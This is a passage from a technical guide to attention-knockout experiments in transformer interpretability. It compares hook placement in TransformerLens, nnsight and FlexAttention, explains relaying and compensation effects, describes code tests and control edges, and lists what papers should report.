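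|---|---|---|---|
| `hook_k` | Key set to zero | 1.68 | Every query that can read key 2 |
| `hook_v` | Value set to zero | 1.15 | Every query that can read key 2 |
| `hook_attn_scores` | Score set to minus infinity | 1.64 | Nothing else |
| `hook_pattern` | Weight set to zero | 1.15 | Nothing else |
| `hook_z` | Head output set to zero | 0 | All the edges this query reads in this head |

If the experimenter blocks every key, the score and weight hooks both produce an output of zero. But a weight hook that also renormalizes the row divides zero by zero, and the resulting NaNs continue into the model because the NaN repair has already run.

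`run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after the pass, but a hook attached with `add_hook` stays until the user removes it. If the normal run comes after the knockout and the hook is still attached, both runs include the cut and the measured effect is zero.

### Why the same weight edit can give two results

HookedTransformer also changes some of the model's parameters when it loads them, and one change affects knockouts. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the value bias, to every value vector in a head. If the attention weights sum to one, this constant reaches the output in full. HookedTransformer therefore moves it from the values to the layer's output bias, which leaves the normal output unchanged.

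Zeroing a weight breaks the assumption that the weights sum to one. Suppose the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 come with a bias of 10, so that the original model uses 11, 12, 13 and 14:

| Edit to key 2 | Drop with the original parameters | Drop after moving the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Score set to minus infinity | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Weight set to zero | 3.62 | 0.60 |

Two groups could therefore zero the same attention weight in the same GPT-2 and report very different effects. This is a good reason to prefer the score hook or to report which parameters the experiment used. In a model with value biases and a learned sink, moving the bias would change the output even without a cut, because the weights on real tokens never sum to one.

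TransformerLens 3 introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the original parameters by default. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing, including the change to the value bias. A user who calls it just to keep old code running may therefore change the result of a weight knockout.

### Which TransformerBridge hooks change the output?

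HookedTransformer needed a new implementation of every type of model, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. TransformerBridge wraps the Hugging Face model instead. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a guide for contributors, recommends TransformerBridge for new work and lists HookedTransformer as deprecated.

Hugging Face's attention module returns the attention weights only after using them, so wrapping the module does not give a hook access to the calculation. TransformerBridge handles this differently depending on the model.

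For models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, TransformerLens recomputes attention step by step. The component that does this, in `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention`, runs the score hook before the softmax and the weight hook after it. It also handles grouped-query attention, sliding windows and score capping.

GPT-2 has a similar component. Its source code, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026), applies the mask, runs the score hook, takes the softmax, runs the weight hook and then multiplies by the values, so edits at either hook change the output. The component also copies shared keys and values for each query head before computing the scores, so the score hook can cut an edge in a single head of a group.

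The base component, `AttentionBridge`, instead calls the original Hugging Face code. Its forward pass adds only an input hook and an output hook around that call, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module*. The GPT-2 component inherits the score hook point, but nothing in this forward pass would run it.

Weight hooks on the base component run too late to change the attention output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.native.model module* describes an attention module that returns its output and its weights. The base component runs `hook_pattern` on the weights after the output has been computed, so editing them there changes only the saved copy.

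TransformerLens's small "native" model uses the base component this way. The component also has settings for OPT and T5, which suggests those models use it too. Its `maintain_native_attention` setting keeps the Hugging Face attention code for models with unusual attention, and the documentation gives attention sinks as an example.

That description fits gpt-oss, but its entry in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* doesn't name the attention component. The entry does mention giving the attention layers a reference to the rotary encoding, which the recomputing component needs. Each possibility carries a different risk:

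- If gpt-oss keeps its native attention, editing the returned weights has no effect.
- If TransformerBridge recomputes the attention, it might leave out the learned sink, which is missing from that component's list of supported features.

On an installed version, the sink is present if the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, and the model uses edits at `hook_pattern` if zeroing a large weight there changes the logits. If the native attention remains, a PyTorch pre-hook on the wrapped Hugging Face module can still edit the mask.

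### The risk of recomputing attention

TransformerBridge runs the real Hugging Face model but recomputes attention, the part that matters most for a knockout. The recomputed attention has to match the original in every detail, but it can fail to. One component read a rotary-encoding setting but never applied it, so on models that used the setting, its result differed from the original by about 0.005. A change recorded in TransformerLens' code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, fixed this.

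An error of that size is easy to dismiss as rounding. TransformerBridge always loads models with eager attention, and TransformerLens warns that comparing it with SDPA gives differences of about 0.001 in float32. The contributor guide forbids attributing such differences to rounding without evidence, since "bugs and accumulated rounding look identical at noise scale". Comparing TransformerBridge with a Hugging Face model that also uses eager attention removes the backend difference, which makes a real error easier to find.

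For Gemma 2, eager attention and SDPA are not mathematically equivalent when SDPA omits the score cap, although the adapter's documentation describes them as equivalent. A larger difference in that case doesn't necessarily mean that the recomputed attention is wrong.

TransformerBridge also adds a start token by default, even for models trained without one, so an experimenter who finds token positions with a separate tokenizer has to include the same token.

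### nnsight

nnsight is another interpretability library that can read and replace values inside a PyTorch model. It exposes the inputs and outputs of each module, but editing the returned attention weights comes too late here as well. Its `source` feature goes further and gives access to individual operations in a module's code, including the function that computes attention. A user can follow that function to the softmax and replace the weights before the next operation multiplies them by the values.

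Placing the cut with nnsight requires loading the Hugging Face model with eager attention. The advantage over TransformerBridge is that nnsight runs the original attention code. But the user has to find the right operation in each model's source, and that operation's name can change when Hugging Face reorganizes the code.

### Registering a custom attention function

A custom function gives similar access without an interpretability library. The user registers it under a new name, along with a function that builds the mask:

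```python
def knockout_attention(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    layer = module.layer_idx
    if layer in cuts:
        attention_mask = copy_and_block(attention_mask, cuts[layer])
    return eager_attention_forward(
        module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs
    )

AttentionInterface.register("knockout", knockout_attention)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("knockout", eager_mask)
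model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="knockout"
)
```

`copy_and_block` copies the mask and writes minus infinity into the chosen cells, as in the pre-hook above. Alternatively, the user can copy the short eager attention function and zero the chosen weights between the softmax and the multiplication by the values.

The eager function should come from the file of the model under study. Gemma 2's version applies the score cap, and gpt-oss's version adds the learned sink. Llama's version does neither and accepts but ignores extra arguments, so using it in Gemma 2 would remove the cap without raising an error.

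This is probably the best route for a study of many Hugging Face models, because the same wrapper can work for all of them. It runs the whole model at eager speed, including layers without a cut. It also can't be combined with TransformerBridge's recomputed attention, which never calls the registered function, so the model would run normally without the cut.

### Writing the cut as a FlexAttention rule

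FlexAttention makes the cut part of the kernel. The user writes a function that returns True for edges to keep, and PyTorch compiles it into the attention computation:

```python
def keep(batch, head, query, key):
    return (key <= query) & open_edge[head, query, key]

block_mask = create_block_mask(
    keep, B=None, H=n_heads, Q_LEN=n, KV_LEN=n
)
output = flex_attention(q, k, v, block_mask=block_mask)
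```

The tensor `open_edge` is True everywhere except at the edges to cut. Keeping the edges in a tensor lets the experimenter change them without writing a new function, though the code has to rebuild the block mask after each change.

A cut in a single head requires `H=n_heads`. With `H=None`, PyTorch computes the block mask from head 0 alone and uses it for all heads. It divides the mask into blocks, normally of 128 by 128 positions, and the kernel skips the `keep` function in any block that is completely open. If the experimenter cuts the edge from position 299 to position 5 in head 3, the kernel never applies the cut, because that block is completely open in head 0. On a 100-token prompt, the only block contains the causal boundary, so the kernel calls `keep` and the same code works.

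A score rule avoids this problem, because the kernel applies it in every block that it processes:

```python
def block_score(score, batch, head, query, key):
    return torch.where(
        open_edge[head, query, key], score, float("-inf")
    )
```

The score rule still needs a causal block mask alongside it. Unlike a rule that only keeps or removes edges, the score rule can strengthen or weaken an edge by adding to its score. For Gemma 2, the rule should apply the cap before the cut.

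FlexAttention doesn't expose the weights, but an experimenter can still calculate the result of zeroing one. The kernel can return the logarithm of each row's softmax denominator. In the four-key example, the denominator is 14.84 without a cut and 10.36 with key 2 blocked. Multiplying the blocked output of 1.64 by 10.36/14.84 gives 1.15, the same output as zeroing the weight. This takes two runs of the kernel on the same queries, keys and values.

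In August 2024, PyTorch announced that FlexAttention reached about 90% of FlashAttention-2's speed in the forward pass and 85% in the backward pass. Unsloth later reported in *long context gpt oss training* that its own FlexAttention code makes training gpt-oss 1.3 to 2 times faster, with the largest gains on long texts. This vendor figure is for training, so it is weak evidence about the speed of a knockout experiment, which usually needs only forward passes. For short prompts, compiling the kernel may take longer than running the experiment with eager attention.

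FlexAttention is more useful for long texts, where eager attention may run out of memory, and for gpt-oss models, which can't use SDPA. Hugging Face's *gpt oss* documentation recommends FlashAttention or FlexAttention for these models, and of the two, only FlexAttention can cut individual edges.

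## How can one tell a failed cut from an edge that does not matter?

If a knockout leaves the output unchanged, the code may have cut nothing, the information may have taken another route, or other parts of the model may have made up for the loss. The edge is unimportant only if none of these happened. Tests of the code can almost rule out a failed cut, but further knockouts are needed to tell the other explanations apart.

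### Information that arrives through other tokens

Information can still pass between two positions when every direct edge between them is cut in every layer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a study of why vision-language models answer worse when the question comes before the image. The study used 250 yes/no questions and blocked the answer position (the last token of the prompt) from attending to the question, the image, or a random stretch of text. The block applied in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B's language model.

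| What the answer position could not read | Change in accuracy, question before image | Change in accuracy, question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| Image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Random text | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

When the question came after the image, the model still got 53.2% of the answers right without direct access to the question, down from 58.8%. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute this to relaying:

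1. In early layers, the tokens between the question and the answer position, such as punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no, read the question.
2. Their own vectors then carry some of its content.
3. The answer position reads those tokens, because the knockout left its edges to them open.

The knockout therefore measures what the direct edges add to the relayed information, which can still be a lot. If guessing would give 50%, the cut removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing.

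Relaying also limits what we can conclude from the two near-zero results for the question and the image. If the question follows the image, the question tokens can attend to the image and pass its content on. Image tokens can likewise attend to a question that comes before them. For one picture, Abhinandan and colleagues compared the image tokens' vectors under two different questions and found that their cosine similarity fell to 0.825 by the final layer (identical vectors would give 1). Cutting the image when the question comes first may therefore also remove information about the question.

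Blocking the relay tokens as well gives a broader test. When the question came first, losing the image lowered performance by 9.6 points under the narrower cut and by 20.4 points when the cut extended to all positions after the question. The researchers treat this only as supporting evidence, because the broader cut behaved less cleanly.

Relay tokens can carry nearly all of the effect. *Instruction Anchor* had Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption images from prompts that also contained misleading text, and cut attention edges in layers 14 to 16. The captions' METEOR score was still 20.0 when the caption tokens could not attend to the image, but it fell to 2.3 when the instruction tokens could not. Someone who tested only the direct edges between caption and image might have concluded that image information no longer mattered in those layers.

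The route that information takes can also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues ran the same knockouts on four audio models. Blocking attention from the answer tokens to the audio clearly hurt speech transcription, but did much less damage when the models answered questions about a recording. For questions, the route through the prompt tokens mattered more. If both tasks used the same code, the damage to transcription makes it less likely that the weak effect on questions came from a failed cut.

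A cut in "all layers" may also miss some layers. *Deneb-Vritra* studies Laya, a model that takes a text and a question and chooses among several options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. Blocking the markers from attending to the text in all 28 encoder layers left accuracy at 90.3%, although the questions were about that text. The option's other tokens could have relayed information from the text to the marker. But Laya also has two attention layers after the encoder that the knockout didn't cover, so the markers could still attend to the text directly there.

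### Information that arrives in other layers

A narrow window can miss an edge that matters, as Geva and colleagues' single-layer cuts did in GPT-2. *Instruction Anchor* repeated its three-layer cuts with other window sizes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The measured values changed slightly, but the edges into the instruction tokens remained the most important, so the conclusion about which route matters is fairly robust to window size, at least in that model.

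The size of an effect can depend much more on which layers the cut covers than on how many. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant images, extending the cut from layers 9–17 to all 28 layers raised the share of failures corrected only from 47% to 57%. Cuts in layers 0–8 corrected 8% to 33%, depending on the dataset, and cuts in layers 18–27 corrected 5% to 13%. Relaying through other tokens also mattered, since blocking only the last token's attention to the irrelevant images in layers 9–17 corrected just 3%.

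*Deneb-Vritra* gives a finer breakdown. The researchers moved each option's name onto a different option's description and counted how often Laya chose the option with the right name and the wrong description. They then stopped each marker from reading its own option's name. These are the results for a fine-tuned version of Laya on 320 questions:

| Layers cut | How often the model followed the name |
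|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Any four-layer window within layers 0–7 | At most 0.6 points lower |
| Layer 14 or layer 15 alone | Less than 5 points lower |
| Layer 16 alone | 25.7% |
| Layers 14–17 | 16.2% |
| All 28 | 3.8% |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the markers would read the names in layers 0 to 7. If they had tested only those layers, they would have got a null result even though the code worked. A null result from a narrow range of layers is therefore weak evidence about the edge in general, especially if some of them are local layers where the edge was already closed.

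### Other parts of the model make up for the loss

An edge can also seem unimportant because the model can get the same information elsewhere. On the full set of 951 questions with their original names, blocking the markers from the names in all layers changed the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy from 86.4% to 86.3%. When the researchers deleted the descriptions, accuracy was 83.8% without the cut and 12.7% with it. The model could use the names but didn't need them when it had the descriptions.

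One input can also hide another's effect by outweighing it. A version of Laya trained on examples with shuffled names followed the misplaced name in only 11.2% of cases. Blocking its markers from attending to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised this to 55.9%. The model had learned to favor the descriptions, but it was still reading the names.

An effect can likewise be spread across many heads. On the two held-out groups of questions, the fine-tuned model followed the name 75.0% of the time. Replacing the outputs of the ten most influential heads with their averages lowered this only to 66.9%, while cutting the name edges in every head of layers 14 to 17 lowered it to 19.4%. Cutting the edges in only one or two heads could easily have looked like a failed cut.

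Later layers may also repair some of the damage. Floro and Benedetto give this as one reason to read their 9–23% reductions as a lower bound on how much the heads contribute. This is plausible, but the bound isn't strict, because a cut before the softmax gives the remaining keys more weight, and that can add to the measured effect.

Measuring the change right after the cut helps separate these cases. If the attention output at the cut layer hardly changes, the edge carried little there. If it changes a lot but the final answer doesn't, later layers either compensated or never used the difference. One can then repeat the cut with all later attention weights held at their normal values, as Zhou and colleagues did in their negation experiment. This stops later heads from redirecting their attention, but the MLPs can still compensate.

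### Which tests should the code pass first?

Tests of the code need only a few prompts and don't measure task accuracy. They work best in float32, where real errors are easier to tell from rounding errors. The prompts should include one longer than any sliding window and a batch with padding. If the experiment generates text, the tests should also cover decoding.

The first test is an **empty knockout**, in which the experimenter runs the full knockout code with no edges listed and compares the logits with those from an ordinary run on the same backend. The logits should normally be identical, or differ by no more than repeated ordinary runs do on the same hardware. This test catches code that changes the model just by being installed, for example by dropping the causal mask or rescaling rows in a model with a learned sink. *Deneb-Vritra* reports a similar check for its patching code, in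 which replacing a layer's internal values with an exact copy changed the output by 0.0. A hook that never runs also passes, so this test alone proves very little about the cut.

The next step is to **compare eager attention with the fused kernel**, again without a cut. This catches a missing score cap, a missing learned sink or a mask that only one backend applies. The experimenter should set the tolerance in advance, well below the smallest effect the study is meant to measure. In *Deneb-Vritra*'s comparison, logits differed by up to 0.00006, which never changed the top answer on the 48 items, and the answers also matched those of Laya's usual 16-bit fused version. Zero disagreements in 48 items is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%, so a study that counts changed answers needs a larger sample.

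With a real cut in place, the experimenter can check the attention weights. Every blocked weight should be exactly zero, and so should every weight on a future token in a causal model. The remaining weights in each row should sum to 1 in ordinary attention and to $(T-B)/(1-B)$ with a learned sink. This check catches reversed masks, masks of ones and zeros, and scores set to 0. The weights must come from the tensor that the model multiplies by the values, not from a returned copy.

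A row's sum won't reveal a cut that blocks too many keys. In the four-key example, blocking key 2 should raise key 1's weight from 0.50 to 0.71. If the code also blocks key 3, key 1's weight rises to 0.91, but the row still sums to 1. Checking the individual weights catches this error, because in the first layer with a cut, each remaining weight should equal its old value divided by $1-B$.

A fused kernel doesn't return attention weights, but the experimenter can recover them by calling it with the same queries, keys and mask, and replacing the values with vectors that have a single 1 in a different place for each key. The output is then the row of weights, here 0.71, 0, 0.21 and 0.07. Long texts need several calls, because each call can cover only as many keys as a value vector has entries.

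The last check is to **make the same cut in two ways**, once by setting the scores to minus infinity and once by zeroing the weights and renormalizing the rest. In the example, both should give 1.64. A result of 1.15 means the renormalization is missing, and 1.68 means the code set the score to 0. The two versions should agree through the whole model if each computes its weights afresh in every layer, though rounding may cause differences in rows where the blocked keys held nearly all the weight. If both versions take their positions from the same list, they will agree even when that list is wrong.

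### The token-replacement test

A stronger test checks every step from finding the token to producing the logits. If no other position can read a token in any layer, replacing that token can't affect what the model computes at other positions.

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" and suppose that each word is one token. To test the cut on "Music", the experimenter

1. blocks "is", "owned" and "by" from reading "Music", in every head of every layer;
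2. runs the model and saves the logits at those three positions;
3. replaces "Music" with another single token, such as "Steel", and runs the model again with the same cut;
4. compares the logits at "is", "owned" and "by".

They must not change beyond rounding error. Call the replaced position $c$ and let $h_r^{\ell}$ be the vector at position $r$ when it enters layer $\ell$. For every position other than $c$, the layer computes

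$$h_r^{\ell+1} = f_\ell\!\left(h_r^{\ell},\ \{h_k^{\ell} : k \le r,\ k \ne c\}\right).$$

The causal mask stops positions before $c$ from attending to it, and the knockout stops positions after $c$ from doing so. At the first layer, the two runs have the same vectors everywhere except at $c$. The formula preserves this from each layer to the next, up to the logits.

The four-key example shows how different versions of a cut behave. Suppose the replacement changes key 2's score from 1.5 to 3.0 and its value from 2 to 9:

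| Treatment of key 2 | Output with original token | Output with replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1.75 | 6.50 | Fails |
| Score set to minus infinity | 1.64 | 1.64 | Passes |
| Weight zeroed, row renormalized | 1.64 | 1.64 | Passes |
| Weight zeroed only | 1.15 | 0.56 | Fails |
| Score set to 0 by mistake | 1.68 | 2.29 | Fails |

Zeroing attention weights without renormalizing fails the test even when the code works as intended, because key 2's score still affects the softmax denominator. Experimenters who use this kind of cut can run the test with renormalization on, which still checks that the cut is applied at the right positions, heads and layers.

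Correct code can fail the test if the cut doesn't cover all layers and all later positions. If the code blocks "Music" only in layer 10, the later tokens can read it in all the other layers. If the code stops only "by" from reading "Music", even in all layers, "is" and "owned" can relay the information. To test code for a narrower experiment, the experimenter should temporarily extend the cut to all layers, all heads and all later positions. The experimenter can also test a single layer by running only that layer on two sets of input vectors that differ only at $c$. With the cut in place, the outputs should differ only at $c$.

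The test excludes the output at the source, "Music", because the residual stream there starts from that token's own embedding, which the residual connection carries to later layers regardless of attention. The logits at that position should therefore change when the token does. The edge from "Music" to itself can stay open, which also avoids a fully masked attention row if the source is the first token.

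The logits at positions before the source should stay the same too, and checking them also tests the causal mask. Abhinandan and colleagues report a result of this kind for a single image followed by a question about either the sport on television or the cat. Between the two questions, the image tokens' vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer, and the word probabilities read from them were exactly equal.

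Two comparison runs help show whether a pass on the main test is meaningful. In the first, replacing "Music" without any cut has to change the later logits. If it doesn't, the test may have compared the same input twice. In the second, replacing "Beats" with the cut in place also has to change them, because code that blocks every token would pass the main test too.

The replacement must leave the number of tokens unchanged, and it shouldn't be a padding token or another token that the software treats specially. Changing an image's pixels doesn't work, because the vision encoder mixes the patches before they reach the language model. The experimenter has to replace one image token's vector where it enters the language model.

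In some architectures, the test must block more positions. According to Abhinandan and colleagues, Gemma 3 lets the tokens of an image read one another in both directions, so the test must also block earlier tokens of the same image. In an encoder such as Laya's, it must block all other positions. Hybrid models that combine attention with recurrent layers have a route between positions that attention knockout cannot close. They will fail the test because of this route, which also matters to the experiment.

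When the test fails, the first layer where a later position's vector differs between the two runs shows where to look. If the vectors differ from the model's first layer on, the position is probably wrong or the hook isn't running. If they start to differ at the first local layer, the problem is probably in how sliding windows are handled.

### Control edges

Code that passes all these tests cuts the right edges, but a change in the output may still have little to do with what those edges carry, because cutting any edge disturbs the model. Cutting control edges shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

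Floro and Benedetto's control blocks the unrelated identity's tokens instead of the related identity's and keeps almost everything else the same. They built 847 pairs of multiple-choice prompts covering 66 cultural items. Each prompt named two identities and offered a neutral answer. One prompt in each pair included the identity related to the item, and the other replaced it with an unrelated one. They measured the connection between the item and its related identity by how much the model's preference for the neutral answer differed between the two prompts.

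They also repeated the cut for the related identity in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with 100 draws per model. These are the changes in the strength of the connection for the four instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Related identity | Unrelated identity | Related identity, random heads (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −0.2% ± 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | 0.0% ± 0.7 |
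| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | +0.2% ± 1.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −0.2% ± 0.8 |

None of the 400 random draws had an effect close to that of the chosen heads. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, but random heads are a somewhat weak control. Floro and Benedetto had chosen the heads whose attention from identities to the item best distinguished the two kinds of prompts. Random heads may attend little to the item, in which case cutting their edges removes almost nothing. A stricter control would use random heads with a similar attention weight on the blocked edges.

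*Deneb-Vritra* compares ten types of edges. Stopping markers from reading their own option's name lowered the rate of following the name by up to 51.9 points in a four-layer window. Stopping them from reading their own description in layers 14 to 17 raised it by 19.3 points. Six other types had much smaller effects:

| Tokens that read | Tokens they could not read | Largest change in any four-layer window |
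|---|---|---|
| Markers | The text | −1.6 points |
| Markers | The question | −2.8 points |
| Markers | Other options | +5.9 points |
| Names | Their own description | +5.0 points |
| Descriptions | Their own name | +2.5 points |
| Names and descriptions | Other options | +5.6 points |

The controls for the question and the text are especially convincing because they removed more attention than the main cut did, so the amount removed can't explain the result. Averaged over all layers and heads, 25% of the markers' attention went to the question and 17% to the text, but only about 5% to their own name.

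A control has to cover the same layers as the main cut. In one experiment, blocking attention from names and descriptions to other options in all 28 layers made the model follow the name about 9 points more often and lowered its accuracy with the original names from 90.3% to 86.6%. Comparing an all-layer cut with a four-layer control would hide this kind of general damage.

The choice of examples can also create an apparent effect. Zhang and colleagues, like Geva and colleagues, ran their knockouts mainly on examples the models already solved. Accuracy on such examples can only fall, so even a harmless disturbance may look damaging. On examples the model gets wrong, accuracy can only rise, so Huynh and colleagues measured both repairs and damage. Stopping image tokens from reading anything earlier in the prompt, in layers 9 to 17, corrected 10% of the failures but spoiled 57% of the correct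 answers. If they had tested only the failures, the knockout would have looked like a modest success. Abhinandan and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing their 250 questions without regard to the model's answers.

### What should a paper report?

For another group to repeat a cut on a different model family, a paper needs to give more than the layer numbers and the words "attention knockout":

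- **Model and software.** The exact model identifier, number format, library versions and attention backend of every run, including the baseline. *Deneb-Vritra*, for example, names torch 2.11 and transformers 5.20.
- **Type of cut.** Whether the code changes scores, weights, keys or values, whether it renormalizes, and where the cut comes relative to any score cap or learned sink.
- **Positions.** A rule for finding the query and key tokens, with an example. The rule should cover start tokens, separators and punctuation. Huynh and colleagues' "text" means everything after the last image, which leaves out the separators between images. *Deneb-Vritra* counts the colon after a name as part of the name.
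- **Layers.** Whether numbering starts at 0, and what the number of a window refers to. *Instruction Anchor* labels a window by its middle layer, while Zhang and colleagues use the first. "Layer 10" therefore means layers 9 to 11 in one study and 10 to 14 in the other.
- **Depth.** The position of the cut as a share of the model's depth, and the number of full-attention layers it covers. Floro and Benedetto's heads lie between 20% and 38% of the way through four models, which is easier to carry over than layers 7 to 16.
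- **Heads.** The procedure for choosing them as well as their numbers, because head 17 in one model has no counterpart with the same number in another.
- **Timing.** Whether the cut applies while the model processes the prompt, while it generates or both, and what the cache already holds when the cut begins.
- **Size.** How many open edges the code cut in each layer, and how much attention weight they carried.
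- **Code tests.** The largest logit difference in the empty knockout, the backend comparison and the token-replacement test, with the tolerance set for each.
- **Controls.** The control edges, their number and attention weight, and their effects with uncertainty intervals.
- **Examples and measure.** How the researchers selected the examples, the accuracy without a cut, and the exact definition of the reported effect.
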